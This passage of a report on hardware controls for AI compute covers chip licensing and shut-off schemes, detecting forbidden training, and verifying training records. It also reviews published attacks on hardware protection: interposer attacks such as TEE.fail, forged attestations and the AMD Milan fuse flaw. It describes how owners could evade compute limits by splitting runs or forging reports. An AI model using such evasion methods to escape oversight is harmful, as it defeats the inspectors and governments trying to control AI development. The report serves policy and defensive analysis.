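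If chips need a licence to run, whoever can withhold licences can stop another country's data centres. At present that power would go mainly to the United States, and countries that import chips would have good reason to refuse chips with this control. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Sastry and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, also warn that oppressive governments could misuse controls on compute within their own borders.

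Proponents would divide the power to shut off chips among several governments. A licence might need signatures from a majority of them or from all of them. But if a chip stops unless every government renews its licence, any one of them can shut it down by refusing to sign. A chip could instead keep running unless several governments jointly order it to stop. This prevents one state from abusing the power, but a hostile owner can keep the chip running by blocking the order. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing control of a shut-off. FlexHEG's designers have concluded that fully automatic checks on the device are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

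### Telling permitted from forbidden training

Ethereum mining was a fixed, public calculation, and Nvidia's limit still failed to recognise it reliably. Forbidden training has no such fixed pattern.

Programs can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But if a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, a program that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 95 training runs and raise 495 false alarms. These programs also cannot tell whether a training run is forbidden, and nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work.

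An owner can also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. RAND gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train and could in theory have been split into 58 jobs of 10^22 each. Small runs can matter too, because further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

Proponents answer that a chip does not have to detect forbidden training if its owner must account for everything it does. If verified records cover 98% of the work a chip could have done in a month, a hidden run could have used at most 2% of the chip's capacity. To check the records, an inspector can take a saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the records are false for a tenth of the stretches and the inspector repeats 30 at random, the chance of missing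 all the false ones is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

This is better than trying to recognise training from its side effects. However, it works only for chips that the inspector knows about, and the methods for checking records are still immature. It also requires a rule about which declared runs to forbid. Puri, whose work Ansari reviews, shows that models far below current compute thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

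## Attack experiments on hardware protection

A test like NIST's shows how a device behaves when nobody is trying to defeat it. Researchers have also attacked hardware protection, first in a forensic duplicator and later in processor features that could guard model weights or help verify limits on compute.

### A forensic duplicator under attack

Meffert and colleagues chose the Tableau TD3, a popular portable device that copies disks and has a built-in hardware write blocker. It has a touch screen, a network connection and a version of Linux on a removable memory card. In an earlier test for the Department of Homeland Security, the TD3 had copied disks completely and accurately. They cite the same test as evidence that the TD3 robustly blocks writes to the original disk.

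The researchers took full control of the TD3 in two ways. With physical access, they changed the operating system on its memory card. They also altered an official firmware update so that an examiner who installed it would unknowingly open the device to remote logins. The administrator's password was an ordinary English word. Installing the update triggered two warnings, one about an invalid signature and one about a hash mismatch, and the researchers were able to change the second to a success message. They thought a hurried examiner might click past the first, because in an earlier study 63% of 42 people had clicked "OK" on pop-up boxes just to close them.

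After taking control of the TD3, they made it overwrite the copied evidence with zeros once it had finished copying and checking. The screen still showed the correct hash. An examiner who hashed the copy again on another machine would have found the damage, and could have made a new copy if the original disk was still available.

The attack cost almost nothing because every tool except Windows was free. Meffert and colleagues say its main limitation is the need for physical access, though they think a fake update sent by email or a disgruntled insider could overcome this. Their paper does not mention a reply from the manufacturer, Guidance Software.

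Meffert and colleagues left attacks on the write-blocked ports to future research, so the evidence that the write blocking itself works still comes from a test with an unmodified device. If the operating system enforces the blocking, rather than a separate circuit, someone who controls that system might be able to switch it off.

The weakness came with networking and updatable firmware. The firmware left one network port open in version 1.4.1 and four in version 1.5 and later. A laboratory could have repeated every conformance test after that update and got the same good results without learning anything about the three new ports. Meffert and colleagues want security tests to become part of forensic tool testing. A developer that buys a device to lock its weights would also need both conformance and security tests.

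### Three attacks through the memory slot

Confidential computing is meant to hide a program's data even from the machine's administrator. Intel sells two versions for its server processors, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP. All three encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The Belgian university KU Leuven, which developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, says its interposer costs less than €50. The device manipulates electrical signals to reach protected memory. Someone with brief access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and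 AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, an attack by the same team that used $10 of equipment. Battering RAM got past those fixes.

The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack recovered the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. This took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

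Much the same group then attacked newer servers, which use a later type of memory, DDR5. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with earlier researchers' estimate of around $170,000, and consider the attack within reach of hobbyists. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the core of the operating system.

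| Attack | Processors affected | Access | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel (SGX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) servers with the older DDR4 memory | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel (SGX) servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel (SGX and TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |

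TEE.fail exploits a design choice by Intel. Intel's earlier version for personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some safeguards and encrypted the same data in the same way each time. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from those patterns.

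These experiments show that an attacker with physical access needs far less money than earlier researchers had assumed. But they were laboratory demonstrations, and researchers mostly publish attacks that succeed, so the results can't establish what share of hardware protections would hold.

### Attestation for Nvidia chips

TEE.fail undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips without breaking the chips themselves. A customer who wants to check a protected AI server needs two reports, one from the main processor about the virtual machine and one from the Nvidia chip about itself. Chuang and colleagues used an extracted Intel key to forge the first report, and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. AI programs running without protection then passed the check.

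Nvidia's H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other chips, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. However, Blackwell's attestation still combines a report from Intel with one from Nvidia, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so a forged Intel report would probably still be dangerous.

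*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found another gap in Blackwell servers. The chips exchange data through a switch that the server's operator manages, and attestation does not yet cover the switch's management software, configuration or routing tables. If the operator misconfigures the switch, by accident or on purpose, a customer who checks the attestation will not detect this.

### What the makers promise

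Intel and AMD both treat these physical attacks as outside the scope of their protections. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and leaves the company's earlier "out of scope" statement unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers physical attacks out of scope. AMD had responded similarly to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

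AMD sometimes fixes flaws that fall outside the protection it promises. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another attack that needs physical access and is outside the company's stated limits, but AMD still released firmware updates for it. Firmware could correct that flaw, whereas for TEE.fail, Intel told the researchers that no update could change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

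The exclusion is reasonable for Intel and AMD's intended customers, who rent machines in guarded data centres, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the same hardware to restrain its owner. Some blockchain services already do this. They let strangers join with machines on their own premises if the machines pass attestation. One such service, BuilderNet, is among the closest existing parallels to a government's limit on a developer's chips. It handles millions of dollars a month, and Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from them undetected.

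Some research on AI oversight excludes physical attacks, as the hardware makers do. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes using attestation to prove facts about large AI models, but does not consider attacks that use interposers or physically swap chips. Its guarantees would be useful between a developer and a customer who trust the same data centre, but an inspector would need stronger ones.

### A flaw that no update can remove

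Hardware protection can sometimes be broken without physical access. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack that lets a malicious cloud operator read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and forge attestations. It works every time. The operator defeats the protection by deliberately misconfiguring the connections inside an AMD processor while the machine starts.

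AMD can correct many such flaws by updating the processor's firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes another flaw that the company fixed this way, in which a malicious operator could change an undocumented setting. But a processor also needs some unchangeable code to check the first piece of firmware before running it. The manufacturer builds that code into the silicon, so fully correcting a mistake in it requires replacing the chip.

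*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) documents a flaw in Milan, a generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. A small security processor on the chip starts the machine and signs its attestations. Its permanent start-up code decrypts some early firmware incorrectly, which let Shen and Qin run their own program on the security processor. AMD had known of the flaw since 2021 and had changed its firmware to contain it, but could not change the start-up code. Milan also does not stop an owner from reinstalling the old firmware. Shen and Qin therefore call the flaw "permanently exploitable".

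To guard against owners who go back to old firmware, AMD made the signing key depend on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware can't calculate the key for a newer version. All these keys come from one root secret, which the factory stores in fuses inside the chip. The circuitry stops later software from reading those fuses but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found that they could work out the secret by writing to the fuses. They could then sign attestations for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

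The missing safeguard was write protection. The attacker needed administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, but did not have to open the case or use special equipment.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a "legacy attack" that the company dealt with in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. When the researchers reported the fuse problem, AMD answered that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on the first step. This answer may satisfy a customer who owns the server and keeps it up to date, but it fails when the owner is the attacker, because the owner can reinstall the old firmware.

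Later AMD generations check the firmware again after decrypting it, which prevents the first step on those chips. Someone who relies on attestation could refuse all reports from Milan processors. That would be safe, but their owners would have to replace them or lose access to whatever the attestation unlocked.

### When the developer owns the data centre

A developer under a compute limit owns its machines, so it could attach an interposer or reinstall old firmware at any time. Chuang and colleagues mention two defences that some blockchain services are adopting: verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre, and accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. Neither helps much if the restricted developer runs the data centre, unless outsiders guard it.

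The cost would not deter a large company. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, with eight chips to a server, has 1,250 servers. Fitting each with a $1,000 interposer would cost $1.25 million, which is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that some models cost to train. One interposer might even be enough, because an extracted key can be used to sign forged reports for any processor. An inspector could partly defend against this by recording each server's key and rejecting any key used for more than one server.

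A forged attestation report can hide which software is running, but it can't restart a chip whose own circuits have halted it. These attacks therefore weaken proposals that rely on attestation from existing processors much more than proposals for new circuits, such as off-switches, or a sealed enclosure. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that nobody has manufactured either of these or tested them against physical attack.

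A developer that uses confidential computing to protect its own weights is in a better position because it can put guards, cameras and locked cages around the servers. But if a cloud provider houses the machines, the developer must again trust the provider's staff not to carry out interposer attacks. Confidential computing was meant to remove the need for that trust.

### Ansari's three classes of adversary

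Whether a chip is secure enough depends on who attacks it. Ansari divides potential attackers of hardware limits on compute into three classes, and sets one standard for companies and groups outside government and another for states.

| Adversary | Likely attacks | What the hardware has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Changed firmware, disguised workloads, mistakes in the licence check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
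| Well-funded groups outside government, in countries with weak enforcement | Reading keys from a chip's power use or radio emissions, disturbing its voltage to upset a licence check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| States with laboratories for taking chips apart | Editing circuits, probing opened chips, planting a hidden flaw during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

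For the first class, Ansari expects attacks on firmware and rules more than on the physical chip, and thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can deal with them in principle. That looks optimistic after TEE.fail, since a company with a large cluster can also afford a $1,000 device and an engineer who knows how to use it. The stronger deterrent is probably that several employees would have to know about the attack, and any of them could report it.

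States could do more to a single chip than other attackers could, but the number of chips they would have to attack limits them too. Ansari worries more about a state that plants a weakness at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then have it. The number of chips is also less of a limit when attackers extract attestation keys, because one successful attack may be enough for many machines.

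### Tamper-evident hardware and inspections

Ansari concludes that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware and stop asking for tamper-proof chips. No known design can keep out a state that has a chip-analysis laboratory and plenty of time.

The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with site visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. For AI chips, inspectors could compare a registry with the chips present, examine seals, and cut open a sample of chips to look for altered circuits. A cheater would have to defeat all of these checks without knowing which chips the inspectors would sample.

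This is a better plan than waiting for a perfect chip, but the recent attacks make it harder to carry out. Battering RAM leaves no trace, so a seal on the AI chip would not show that someone had attached an interposer to the main processor's memory and later removed it. Inspectors would have to seal the memory slots or the whole server, and keep cameras on the room. The attack on Milan permanently alters fuses inside the processor, but an inspector would have to know about the attack to look for the changes.

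Sampling also works much less well if one stolen key is enough to cheat. If a developer had to alter 5% of its 1,250 servers, an inspector who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. If the developer needed to alter only one, the chance would be less than 5%. Both figures assume that the developer has not restored the altered servers before the inspector arrives.

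Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, describe their highest level of assurance for AI audits as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips.

### When detection comes too late

Opponents of relying on inspections can reply that an inspector who finds a broken seal a month after someone opened a server learns that the weights may have been copied, but can't recover them. Missing nuclear material still has to be stored and moved, whereas weights, as Ansari acknowledges, can spread without such physical limits once copied. The one advantage Ansari mentions is that the largest models take up terabytes, so someone may notice the copying while it is happening.

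This objection is very strong when the threat is theft. Tamper evidence deters an owner who has signed an agreement and has something to lose, because tampering brings a penalty. That penalty means little to a foreign intelligence service or to an insider who has already left the country, so a lock against them has to hold at the first attempt.

Periodic inspection is less useful for enforcing limits on compute, but it still has some value. A large cluster could finish the training in about twelve days, so an inspector who came every three months would usually arrive after the forbidden model existed. The government could still fine the company, take away its chips or ban the model's use, and the prospect of these penalties might deter the company from trying. But the government could not be sure it had found every copy of the model. More frequent automatic checks would shorten the delay,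 but they would probably rely on attestation, whose keys Chuang and colleagues extracted.

Hardware that destroys its own keys when someone opens it would do so before a thief who has to break into the enclosure could take the weights. This would not have prevented the attack on Milan, which needed only software.
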